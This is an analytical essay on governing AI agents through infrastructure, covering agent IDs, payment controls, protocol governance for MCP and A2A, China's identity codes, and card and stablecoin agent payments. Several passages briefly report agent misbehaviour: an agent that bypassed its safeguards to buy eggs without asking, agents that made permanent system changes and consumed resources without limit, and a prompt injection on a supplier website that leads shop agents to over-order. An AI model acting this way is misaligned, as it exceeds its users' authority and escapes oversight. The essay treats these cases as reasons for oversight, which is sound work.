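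An agent could avoid that check by using the bank's ordinary website as a person would. Many users would still choose the interface built for software because it is more convenient, but that would not persuade someone with a reason to hide.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) worked out the identifier in more detail. They assign each ID to an instance, roughly one user's session with an AI system, because the same model can behave quite differently in two sessions. The access token that Mara's assistant obtained for her trip to Lisbon works with only one service, but an ID could identify the assistant to both the travel company and a hotel. IDs could also link agents to one another. If a user has one agent start 500 more, each to persuade a different voter, investigators could trace a complaint about any of them back to the first.

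An attacker could alter an ID in transit, forge one in a trusted company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with the first two, but the third requires a way to tie the ID to what the agent sends. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials for now. A payment service might allow an agent without an ID fewer requests per hour but should still serve that agent, a much milder measure than a correspondent bank's refusal.

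### Shared infrastructure for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to nine kinds of systems outside the agents. If training an agent is like teaching someone to drive, these systems are like traffic lights and speed cameras. The table applies each kind to Mara's trip and lists one difficulty that Chan, Wei and colleagues acknowledge.

| Purpose | Component | On Mara's trip | Difficulty |
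|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Identity binding | Links the assistant to Mara or her employer, not necessarily in public | Less anonymity, for example for whistleblowers |
| Attribution | Certification | Vouches that the assistant deletes her passport details after use | Some properties are very hard to verify |
| Attribution | Agent ID | Presents the identity link and certificates to each service | Attackers can steal it or use it to pick targets |
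| Interaction | Agent channel | Gives agents a separate entrance to the booking site | Too few agents may use it |
| Interaction | Oversight layer | Asks Mara before the assistant buys a costly ticket | People ignore frequent warnings |
| Interaction | Communication between agents | Lets two agents agree on how to handle her data | Spam and malicious instructions can spread |
| Interaction | Commitment device | Holds the payment until the ticket arrives | The agent may commit her to something she doesn't want |
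| Response | Incident reporting | Lets the travel company's agent report a hijacked assistant | False reports can swamp the system |
| Response | Rollback | Cancels a mistaken booking | Some acts are irreversible, and users may grow careless |

Some of these proposals help the first company that adopts them. An oversight layer protects Mara even if nobody else has one. An ID, however, is useful only if other companies recognise it, so its promoters face the problem SWIFT had in the 1970s. Companies with large networks have an advantage, and they may refuse to recognise their rivals' IDs.

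A flaw in a widely used system is also hard to remove. The internet's routing protocol, BGP, lets a network announce a route without proving that it has one. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally took the site down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version of BGP with checks.

Certificates can mislead people too. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. A 2009 study found the certified sites significantly less trustworthy than the uncertified ones, presumably because dishonest sites had the most to gain from a seal of approval.

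Chan and colleagues call agent infrastructure a platform for policies and norms that is "not itself a complete solution", partly because it does not settle who is liable for an agent's mistakes. Blycha and colleagues think a responsible company director could not approve an agent without measures to limit and revoke its authority, which suggests that liability law could create demand for such measures.

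### Denton's comparison with payments

In September 2025, Peter Denton of the Bank of England's Payments Operations Division argued for overseeing AI agents through payment systems. His post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, appeared on the Bank's staff blog and is a personal view, not the Bank's policy.

Many plans for controlling AI focus on the chips needed to train large models. Chips are a useful control point because few firms supply them, authorities can detect and measure their use, and suppliers can withhold them. But limits on training do not restrict what a finished model does, and tools can make that model far more capable. Denton argues that money may be a crucial tool, since an agent that can make payments could hire people, buy computing power to copy itself, or advertise to influence opinion.

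Financial activity has the same four properties: it is quantifiable, concentrated, detectable and excludable. The last three correspond to the conditions of concentration, visibility and power to refuse. Quantifiability adds something, because a regulator can limit an amount instead of banning an activity. Denton lists five possible rules:

- registration of the wallets that agents control
- stricter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach financial services
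- limits on what these wallets may pay for, or on the number or value of payments
- procedures for flagging unusual payments by agents and referring them for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

People would keep their present freedom over their own money, while agents would have ring-fenced access that authorities could withdraw. Denton calls this "reversible unhobbling". Unhobbling means making a trained model more capable without much extra computing power, and Denton argues that governments could scale back the controls if fears about agents proved exaggerated. Central banks might hold the emergency powers and consumer regulators might register the wallets, or a new authority could take on the whole task.

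The rules would depend on one another. If a regulator capped each wallet at 1,000 dollars a day, someone with 50 wallets could still spend 50,000 dollars a day unless the register showed that all 50 belonged to the same person. American derivatives regulators already collect personal information on large traders to add up their positions across accounts and brokers, as Chan and colleagues note in their paper on visibility.

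A cap would also miss small mistakes. Denton mentions a journalist whose OpenAI agent bypassed its safeguards and spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking. Few caps would have prevented this. The card company could have prevented it by asking the journalist to confirm the purchase, because that check would not have depended on the agent behaving as intended.

Agents could also pay in cryptocurrency under a pseudonym. Denton replies that most hiring and purchasing still involves regulated finance, and that crypto users have to exchange their tokens for ordinary money somewhere. Denton adds that even decentralised networks tend to develop hubs, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers. But the issuer of the rouble token A7A5 is a hub beyond Western governments' reach.

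*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) turns a similar idea into a routine called Know Your Agent, modelled on banks' checks on their customers. A firm would establish which legal person stands behind an agent, what the agent can do, what it is allowed to do, and who can pause it or put things right. The firm would have to keep checking, because an agent may change its tools or switch to another company's model.

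### Harms that need no payment

An agent can break into a computer or spread propaganda without buying anything, so Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale" is too strong. Somebody pays for the computing power, but that payment may look like any other software bill. If a fraudster pays 200 dollars a month for an AI service and uses it to write 10,000 scam emails, the card company sees only the 200 dollars.

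Agents can also do damage that nobody intended. In case studies in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents given brief conversational tasks made permanent changes to computer systems and used resources without limit. A spending limit might eventually have stopped the resource use, but not the permanent changes.

Separate rules for agents also work only if banks can tell an agent's payment from a person's. If an agent types its user's card number into an ordinary checkout page, the payment may look like the user's own. New York banks had a similar problem when European banks removed the names from payment messages.

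Payment controls are suited to stopping fraud, unauthorised purchases and attempts to buy resources. To counter intrusion or persuasion by agents, a government would have to rely on other operators, such as model providers, email services and social media platforms. These operators generally lack the detailed screening duties that banks have.

### The internet: surveillance without exclusion

The internet, which Farrell and Newman compare with SWIFT, shows that concentration alone does not give a government the power to exclude. Engineers designed it to route data around blockages, and in the 1990s many people believed no government could control it. But by the time of the 2019 study, about 300 undersea cables carried 97 per cent of internet traffic between continents, and a few American companies handled a huge share of the world's data.

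The United States used these hubs for surveillance, especially after 2001. The PRISM programme let it compel technology companies to produce records about foreigners. It also had telecommunications companies such as AT&T help it collect data in bulk from the internet's main lines.

The US government could not make online companies cut off a foreign business in the way the Treasury could with correspondent accounts. American policy had left online companies largely to regulate themselves, and a 1996 law protected them from liability for what their users posted. The government had also handed management of domain names to ICANN, a private non-profit. This restraint was partly a choice, since successive administrations thought an open internet served American business and helped spread democracy. Even an American official's request that Twitter delay a technical shutdown during protests in Iran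 in 2009 was controversial.

Oversight of agents could develop in the same way. A government might be able to subpoena a model provider's logs but have no legal power to order a website to refuse an agent. Payments have an advantage here because regulators already supervise banks, and banks already have to block certain transactions. This is a stronger reason for Denton's choice of payments than concentration is. Farrell and Newman also warn that states that fear exclusion may build alternatives, as Russia did with its messaging system.

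### What governments should provide

In *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, a personal analysis on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Chan expects companies to build most of this infrastructure. Chan reasons that customers prefer agents they can control, and that websites want to keep out spam while still letting agents shop. But companies might still set default spending limits too high or hide the undo button, so Chan argues that consumer agencies should test new products.

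The only task that clearly requires a government is providing access to the systems that verify official identity documents, so that a firm's agent can prove to a supplier whom it represents. Beyond that, Chan wants governments to monitor whether private systems are secure, treat all agents fairly and work with one another. If these systems fall short, governments could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate them, or set up public institutions. But governments may lack the skills to build the systems themselves, and users may distrust what they build.

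The case for government involvement is stronger where a failure could spread. Suppose 200 shops use the same company's agent to order stock, and an attacker hides an instruction on a supplier's website that makes the agents order far too much. Each shop would see one strange order, and only someone who could combine data from many shops would see the attack. Chan suggests shared monitoring of anonymised data and "circuit breakers" that temporarily restrict agents, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move sharply.

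Companies have less reason to pay for these, because customers seldom choose an agent for its effect on the wider system. This fits Kraakman's test, under which the law should intervene where gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to act. American authorities standardised stock market circuit breakers only after the 1987 crash and set up a council to watch for systemic financial risks only after the 2008 crisis, so authorities that wait for evidence may not act until after a disaster.

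### Risks among many agents

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats multi-agent risks as a separate problem. It defines them as risks that arise from agents' incentives, such as collusion, or from the structure of the system, such as cascading failures. One expert feared that people would lose track of millions of interacting agents. Another comment described multi-agent systems more as a catalyst for other risks than as a risk in themselves.

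In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that general intelligence could first emerge from a network of specialised agents, none of which has it alone. They regard MCP and A2A as critical to this because the protocols let agents find and combine one another's skills. Testing each agent separately would miss intelligence that emerges this way. Since central oversight may be impossible, they propose several layers of protection, beginning with agent markets insulated from the open internet and the financial system. Agents would get outside data through vetted gateways, and people would check their actions before they took effect in the real world. The design is for a future network and has not yet been tested.

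*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) explores separate currencies for agents, which could keep a crisis among them from spreading to the rest of the economy. But it concludes that a fully sealed market would be useless because agents also have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. The exchange between agents' currency and ordinary money would then be an obvious place for controls, as it is with cryptocurrency.

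*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings by who is able to act. A company can control all the agents in its own claims department. In a marketplace, several companies can agree on shared rules. On the open internet, nobody is in charge, and safety depends on public infrastructure and collective action. Mara's assistant moves from the first setting to the third when it contacts a travel company it found online. A marketplace can expel a member that breaks the rules, as SWIFT can, but a company acting on its own on the open internet can only refuse to deal with the agent.

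*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* finds that governments and companies are converging on principles for single agents, but that many problems in multi-agent security remain open.

### Privacy, competition and concentrated power

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the AI governance researcher Noam Kolt, points out that developers can design agents to record their own actions automatically, which no human employee does. These records make oversight easier, but they also make it easier to surveil users, because the records of an agent that books people's travel and answers their letters contain details of their lives.

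Chan and colleagues reply in their visibility paper that authorities should collect only as much information as the risk justifies. A regulator might normally see only statistics and have to show a compelling need before seeing a named user's records. The US Treasury's searches of SWIFT data faced similar limits, but the data was still transferred in bulk. Monitoring without storage would protect privacy better, but it would lose evidence that investigators might need later.

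Identifiers could also harm competition. If important services accepted only agents from certified deployers, users would have to choose one of those deployers, even if it logged too much or worked poorly in their language. Chan and colleagues suggest free, automatic certificates for agents that people run themselves, modelled on those that the non-profit Let's Encrypt issues to websites. But a website certificate shows only that its holder controls a domain, not that the holder is honest. Similarly, making an agent's certificate easier to get would make it less informative about who is responsible for the agent.

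The last objection is that governments or companies could use these controls against critics and competitors. Denton would answer that authorities can reverse the controls, but that may be difficult in practice. The Treasury began searching SWIFT's messages as an emergency measure in 2001 and still does so. Another answer is to require identifiers only for dangerous tools, such as laboratory services that handle pathogens.

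Even without abuse, a service that fears blame for harmful agents might refuse every agent it cannot identify, much as banks closed the accounts of whole groups of customers. As an alternative to mandatory refusal, Chan and colleagues suggest that when courts decide how far people who run their own agents are liable for harm, they could consider whether those people used identifiers and logs. This would put the pressure on the person running the agent and give services less reason to turn away harmless agents, but it would not work against people nobody can trace.

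## 2025–2026: companies and governments set the protocols

An identity check for agents can become part of a protocol only if the people who write the protocol agree. Two people have the final say over MCP, and representatives of eight companies have steered A2A. China's government has published its own standards, with an identity code for each agent, and it plans to make the codes compulsory. The United States has promoted voluntary standards, but in June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two of the company's models.

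### Who can change MCP and A2A

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no standard field for naming the person or firm that an agent is acting for. Suppose a bank wants every MCP request to include one. Under the project's rules for contributors, only recognised members may submit changes to the specification, so the bank's engineer would first have to contribute for two or three months and find sponsors. The core maintainers would then vote on the proposal, and the two lead maintainers could veto the result. If the proposal passed, the field would appear in a later version of MCP, which developers could adopt or ignore.

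Lead maintainers hold the role for life, and they appoint and remove the six other core maintainers. The rules let the project revoke a role for misconduct or long inactivity, but Bucknall and colleagues object that the community cannot remove a lead maintainer whose decisions it opposes.

Bucknall and colleagues also write that only two people could decide to make the leadership more accountable, which is slightly too strong. Only the lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol can propose a change to its governance rules, but two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it, and so must LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company to which the project belongs. The vote is a weak check, however, because the lead maintainers can replace the core maintainers.

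MCP's lead and core maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and no seats are reserved for companies. But all of them work for the eight companies that dominate the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), to which Anthropic gave the protocol in December 2025. These are the foundation's platinum members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The charter allows at most eight platinum members, and the same eight companies have held the places since the foundation's launch.

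Each platinum member of the Agentic AI Foundation appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget, and one to the technical committee. Gold members share one board seat and have none on the committee. Silver and associate members have no seats on either. The foundation had 247 members by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), so 239 of them either shared one of the nine board seats or had no representative.

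For the foundation's first three years, any platinum member that contributed a project can veto changes to the charter, new policies, a higher cap or additional projects. Bucknall and colleagues identify these members as Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. They found neither the cap nor the veto in two comparable Linux Foundation funds, which also give lower tiers more seats. The veto covers the foundation's affairs, while MCP's maintainers still control the protocol's text. But some people have roles in both groups, including one of MCP's lead maintainers, who chairs the foundation's technical committee.

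Forkast reports that Agent2Agent (A2A) joined the foundation in August 2026 and kept its own steering committee. In March 2026, A2A's governance file gave Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM one seat each on that committee. Each company chose its own representative, and the committee decided by majority vote if it could not reach a consensus. The committee was supposed to decide on a new makeup, possibly through elections, to take effect 18 months after the project began.

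The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's 150 or more supporters, some of them direct competitors, would stay together only under "governance that no single participant controls". No single company controls A2A's committee, but most supporters have no vote on it.

### The IETF's random selection and recall

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, has no members and lets anyone take part. Its working groups decide by rough consensus, which they often gauge by asking people to hum. A committee of ten people, drawn at random from regular participants, appoints most of the leaders. If 20 eligible participants petition to remove a leader, a second randomly drawn committee considers the case.

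| | MCP | A2A (March 2026) | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the final say on the protocol | Two lead maintainers | Eight company representatives | A steering group, after a working group reaches rough consensus |
| How they get the position | Founding role, or appointment as a successor | Their company appoints them | A randomly drawn committee appoints them |
| How long they serve | For life | Until their company replaces them | Usually two years |
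| Who can remove them over a decision | Nobody | Their company | A randomly drawn recall committee, by a three-quarters majority |

The IETF is less open in practice than these rules suggest. Companies pay employees to take part full-time, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 per cent of drafts from 2010 to 2019. Critics also say that its confrontational style of debate keeps non-profit organisations away.

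Submitting a proposal also does not guarantee that anyone will adopt it. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) submitted the draft *Agent Identity Managenment* to the IETF in November 2025. It expired six months later without becoming a standard.

### Speed, security and the right to leave

The main defence of MCP's structure is that a fast-growing project needs quick and consistent decisions. Model Context Protocol gives this reason for keeping the group of core maintainers small. The history of the internet partly supports this. In the 1980s, international standards bodies designed a set of protocols called OSI to replace the internet's, with backing from the European Community and companies such as IBM. Reconciling so many interests made the specifications very complicated, and companies struggled to build compatible products. By the early 1990s, many of the OSI committees were using the internet's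 protocols for their own email.

But OSI lost to protocols from the IETF's community, which let anyone take part and required proposals to come with working software. OSI's defeat is a better argument against negotiating a complete standard before anyone has built it than for appointing leaders for life.

Strong leaders could also impose security measures that developers would be slow to adopt voluntarily. Bucknall and colleagues agree that this is possible but describe a case where it did not happen. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported that MCP's official software kits pass the command that starts a local server to the operating system without checking it. An attacker who can change a host's settings could therefore run harmful code. One proposed fix would have let hosts start only verified servers. Anthropic replied that the developers of host applications were responsible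 for protecting their settings. The reply may have been reasonable, because the fix would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its developer adapted it, but the decision left the burden with thousands of developers.

The licence allows anyone who dislikes how the maintainers run MCP to copy the specification and develop a separate version, called a fork. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, because most of the companies that might support one already support MCP through the foundation. They also point out that people who never contribute to MCP may still have an interest in how it is run, if it becomes as important as its supporters expect. They do not claim that anyone has abused the present arrangement.

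The same lock-in would give a government less control than it might seem. A rival can replace MCP only by persuading most users to move, but an agent can avoid an identity requirement in a new version of MCP if just one useful server still accepts the old version.

### China's identity codes

On 26 June 2026 the Chinese government announced seven national standards for connecting agents, numbered GB/Z 185-2026. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, descriptions of what agents can do, discovery, interaction between agents, and calls to tools. The last four overlap heavily with MCP and A2A. The two on identity go beyond those protocols and are the closest existing example of a state-designed identity system for agents.

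China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains how the identity system works:

1. The agent's owner applies to an organisation called a registration service provider, which verifies the agent.
2. The provider opens an account, assigns a code that belongs to this agent alone, and issues credentials with which the agent can prove its identity.
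3. Before two agents interact, each checks the other's identity.
4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

If an agent in Shanghai took deposits for hotel rooms it never booked, the provider could suspend the agent's registration. Every agent that follows the standards should then refuse to deal with it. Under A2A, each company would have to learn of the fraud separately. Suspending one agent is also more precise than disconnecting a whole bank from SWIFT. But the fraudster could try to register a new agent, so the usefulness of a suspension depends on how well the provider checks new applicants.

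The ministry's explanation does not specify who may become a provider or on what grounds a provider may revoke a registration. If the government chose a few providers and could order them to revoke codes, it would have a chokepoint over every agent that needed a code. If many competing companies could issue codes, a refused applicant might go to a less careful provider.

The architecture also includes services for discovering agents and routing messages between them. If most agents used a few routing services, the companies running them could hold a position like SWIFT's. The standards also allow direct exchanges between agents, so this may not happen.

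For now, the standards are guidance that companies may ignore. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, from a European office that monitors Chinese standards, reports that the authorities plan to make the identity code standards mandatory after pilot tests. Yicai's *中国发布首个智能体互联国家标准体系* (2026), a Chinese report of the announcement, adds that more than 50 companies were taking part in pilots. The official who presented the standards gave no date for the change and said guidance leaves room for different technical approaches while the industry develops. The authorities also plan standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them.

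The ministry says MCP and A2A do not fully meet the industry's needs. Huawei helped to develop the Chinese standards, according to Ma's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, but it also uses A2A to connect its phones' assistant to agents inside other apps. Tencent is connecting its messaging app WeChat to phone assistants in the same way. Alibaba joined the AAIF as a gold member in August 2026. Chinese companies may therefore combine A2A messages with Chinese identity codes, especially if the codes become mandatory before the rest of the series.

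A mandatory code would also affect foreign companies. SESEC warns that all agents operating in China may soon need one, and considers it highly likely that China will propose its protocols to international standards bodies. China could enforce a code at home even if no other country adopted it. The promoters of OSI lacked that advantage once their governments stopped insisting on OSI.

### Voluntary standards and ways to make them binding

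The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops technical standards but does not regulate companies, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Bucknall and colleagues report that the initiative has so far supported a concept paper on how to identify agents and authorise their actions, and a request for public comments on agent security. NIST works with the companies that develop the existing protocols. The initiative's stated aims include making agents trustworthy and cementing American dominance in the technology. Unlike the Chinese series, it has not produced a national system for issuing or revoking identities.

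The EU regulates agents mainly through its AI Act, which places duties on companies that provide or use AI systems and does not prescribe an agent protocol. In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary framework for organisations that deploy agents. The International Telecommunication Union, whose predecessor committee helped develop OSI, is developing standards for agents but cannot compel companies to use them.

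All eight platinum members of the AAIF are American companies, so the United States has more legal reach over MCP's leadership than any other government. But no law seems to let it dictate a protocol's contents, and even if one did, an order to the maintainers would change only future versions.

Governments have more power over the companies that use a protocol. They can make a standard a condition of doing business in their country, as China plans to do, or of selling to the government. The spread of HTTPS, the encrypted version of the protocol that browsers use, shows how this can work. Engineers had standardised HTTPS by 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. It became widespread after browsers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, Let's Encrypt offered free certificates, and the US government required all federal websites to support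 HTTPS by the end of 2016.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar steps for MCP. Official software could warn users before an agent connects to an unverified server, and government agencies could require certification for critical servers. Suppliers that want government contracts would then have a reason to comply, but agents that never deal with the government could avoid the requirement.

### The order to Anthropic in June 2026

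When the US government wanted to restrict powerful AI systems quickly, it ordered a model provider to do it. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

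*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The government had not published the legal basis, but the Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a letter, which takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had already used this power to block sales of advanced chips to China.

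The power less clearly covers the use of a model over the internet. A model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are fairly easy to treat as exported technology. But the model runs on Anthropic's servers and customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected foreign employees but not foreign customers. The government could also argue that some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

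The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could help someone use a cyberweapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the test had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

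By 27 June the government had partly lifted the ban and was deciding which companies could use the models, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026). OpenAI had also agreed to let the government screen the users of a new model. The Commerce Department removed the remaining restrictions on 30 June, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (Chatham House, 2026).

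The episode shows that a model provider can be an effective chokepoint for refusing service. After receiving one letter, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours, which no order to the publishers of MCP could have achieved. But Anthropic lacked the information to apply the order precisely, so it had to turn away Americans whom the order did not cover, whereas a correspondent bank can pick out a listed customer by name. The order also responded to what the models might help someone do, so the episode does not show whether a provider could find and stop one harmful agent among millions of lawful ones.

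Anthropic's customers could also turn to other models. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the ban was hard to sustain while comparable models remained available. The ban's reversal is weak evidence for this, since Anthropic also agreed to more safeguards and both sides wanted a quick settlement. But shared protocols give companies more freedom to choose between model providers, as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) notes. A company whose tools all use MCP can connect them to another provider's model without rebuilding each connection.

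The legal position remained unsettled after the ban ended. An executive order earlier in June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. The legal site Just Security noted that the order did not create a mandatory licence and cited no law that would allow one. According to the Center for American Progress, the administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. Banks, by contrast, can check a published sanctions list to see whom they must refuse.

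## 2025–2026: payment networks, websites and company gateways admit or refuse agents

Card networks, online shops and employers already check AI agents and turn some of them away, mostly to protect their own business rather than on a government's orders. Visa vets agents before it vouches for them. Amazon blocks shopping agents it has not authorised, although an appeals court has made it harder to use hacking law against the companies that build them. Company gateways log what employees' agents do and can stop them.

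### Card payments by agents

A shop that receives an order from an agent needs to know which agent sent it and whether the customer approved the purchase. Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025 to help with both. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent and gives those it approves a signing key. When an approved agent visits a shop's website, it signs its request and includes its intention to look at or buy a product, data that helps the shop recognise the customer, and payment details.

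Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the shop reconstructs the signed text from the request and checks it with the agent's public key. A match shows that the request came from the holder of the key and that nobody altered it on the way. A signed agent card in A2A shows much the same, but in Visa's protocol, Visa has also vetted the signer. The shop relies on that vetting, much as a correspondent bank relies on a respondent's checks of its own customers.

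Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, also requires agents to register. The agent receives a token that stands in for the card number. If someone hijacks the agent, the customer's bank can cancel the token without cancelling the card. Visa could withdraw an agent's public key, and shops that check signatures would then no longer recognise the agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, focuses on proving what the user approved. Suppose Mara asks her assistant to buy a suitcase for under 150 euros. If she is at her computer when it finds one, she signs a "cart mandate" that lists the suitcase and its price. If she wants the assistant to buy without asking again, she signs an "intent mandate" in advance that states the price limit. If the assistant then spends 300 euros, the signed record shows that it exceeded her instructions, which an MCP access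 token could not show.

The card network receives less information than the shop. In an ordinary purchase, it receives details of the shop, the amount and the card, but usually not the goods. AP2 adds a "payment mandate", which indicates to the network and the customer's bank that an agent was involved and whether the customer was present. A bank could use this to set lower limits for agents, as Denton proposed, but only for agents that declare themselves.

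These records could matter most when something goes wrong. British and EU law generally requires a bank to refund payments the customer did not authorise, so a signed mandate could decide who bears the loss. It is less clear what should happen when the agent stays within its mandate but buys a poor suitcase. In January 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates consumer finance in Britain, opened a review of AI in retail financial services that covers agents acting for consumers.

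Private bodies are also developing protocols for agents. 葉 (2026) reports in *AI代理治理成新焦點 全球加速部署問責與信任機制* that the American Arbitration Association and its partners are introducing a protocol that lets agents find and verify a deal's terms and dispute procedure. The company Proof has released x401, a protocol for verifying the person or firm that authorised an agent, and plans to submit it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards.

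### Stablecoin payments with x402

Card payments are impractical for an agent that buys data for a fraction of a cent, because the fee would exceed the price. The American crypto exchange Coinbase released the x402 payment protocol for such purchases in May 2025. Its name comes from 402, the web status code for "payment required". When an agent requests a page, the seller's server returns this code with a price and a wallet address. The agent's wallet signs a stablecoin payment, and the agent repeats the request with the payment attached. The server either checks the payment itself or uses a company called a facilitator, which checks the payment and submits it to the blockchain.

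| | Card payment | Stablecoin payment with x402 |
|---|---|---|
| What identifies the payer | A card account, which the bank links to a named customer | A wallet address, which need not reveal a name |
| Who can refuse the payment | Shop, card network, customer's bank | Seller, wallet company, and facilitator if the seller uses one |
| What can happen afterwards | The bank can reverse a disputed payment | The stablecoin's issuer can freeze the tokens |

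Circle issues USDC, the dollar stablecoin that x402 commonly uses, and can freeze it at any address. Tether can do the same with its own tokens. But a freeze comes after the seller has delivered, so it works better for pursuing stolen money than for preventing a harmful purchase. A facilitator can screen wallet addresses before a payment goes through, but a seller who dislikes the screening can do without one.

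x402's developers counted more than 100 million payments by December 2025. At an average of one cent each, 100 million payments would total only $1 million, and the count does not separate real purchases from tests. The division between cards and stablecoins may become less clear. Electronic Payments International's *Visa introduces framework* reports that Visa is working with Coinbase to make its agent protocol compatible with x402.

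### Signed requests to websites

Websites have long relied on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the browser or program making a request. Anyone can write anything in it, so a shopping agent can be labeled as Chrome. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under discussion at the IETF, replaces the string with a signature. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address, and the agent includes the key's address in each signed request. The website can then use the key to check that the request came from that operator. Visa's protocol uses the same signing method, and Digital Transactions reports that Cloudflare is working with Mastercard and American Express to apply Web Bot Auth to shopping by agents.

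Fraudsters can sign requests too, so the website's owner still has to decide which operators to admit. The owner also learns nothing about agents that do not sign, but can treat them with more suspicion.

Many websites leave these checks to a company such as Cloudflare, which receives their visitors' requests first, filters out attacks and passes on the rest. About a fifth of all websites use Cloudflare. Because it can read and refuse requests, it is closer to being a chokepoint than the publisher of any agent protocol. But each website's owner can choose whom to admit and can switch to a competitor. Some of the largest online shops also block agents themselves.

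### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

The AI search company Perplexity makes the Comet browser, which has an optional Assistant that can shop for its user. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to use the Amazon store. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

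Amazon sued Perplexity in a California federal court on 4 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that Perplexity's Comet browser was disguised as Chrome and that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026 the court ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court did not count customers' permission as Amazon's. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported, and threw it out on 4 August.

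The appeal turned on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, Comet runs on the user's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges found the clearest explanation of this in EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which digital rights groups and the browser maker Mozilla filed in support of Perplexity.

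The judges concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool, so Perplexity had probably not broken either law. They also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal liability (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They considered Amazon's evidence of harm weak, since part of it was that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price.

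The ruling decides only that Amazon was unlikely to win under the two hacking laws on the evidence so far. Cooley points out that the result could differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The judges also left Amazon free to regulate its site through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider but was refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

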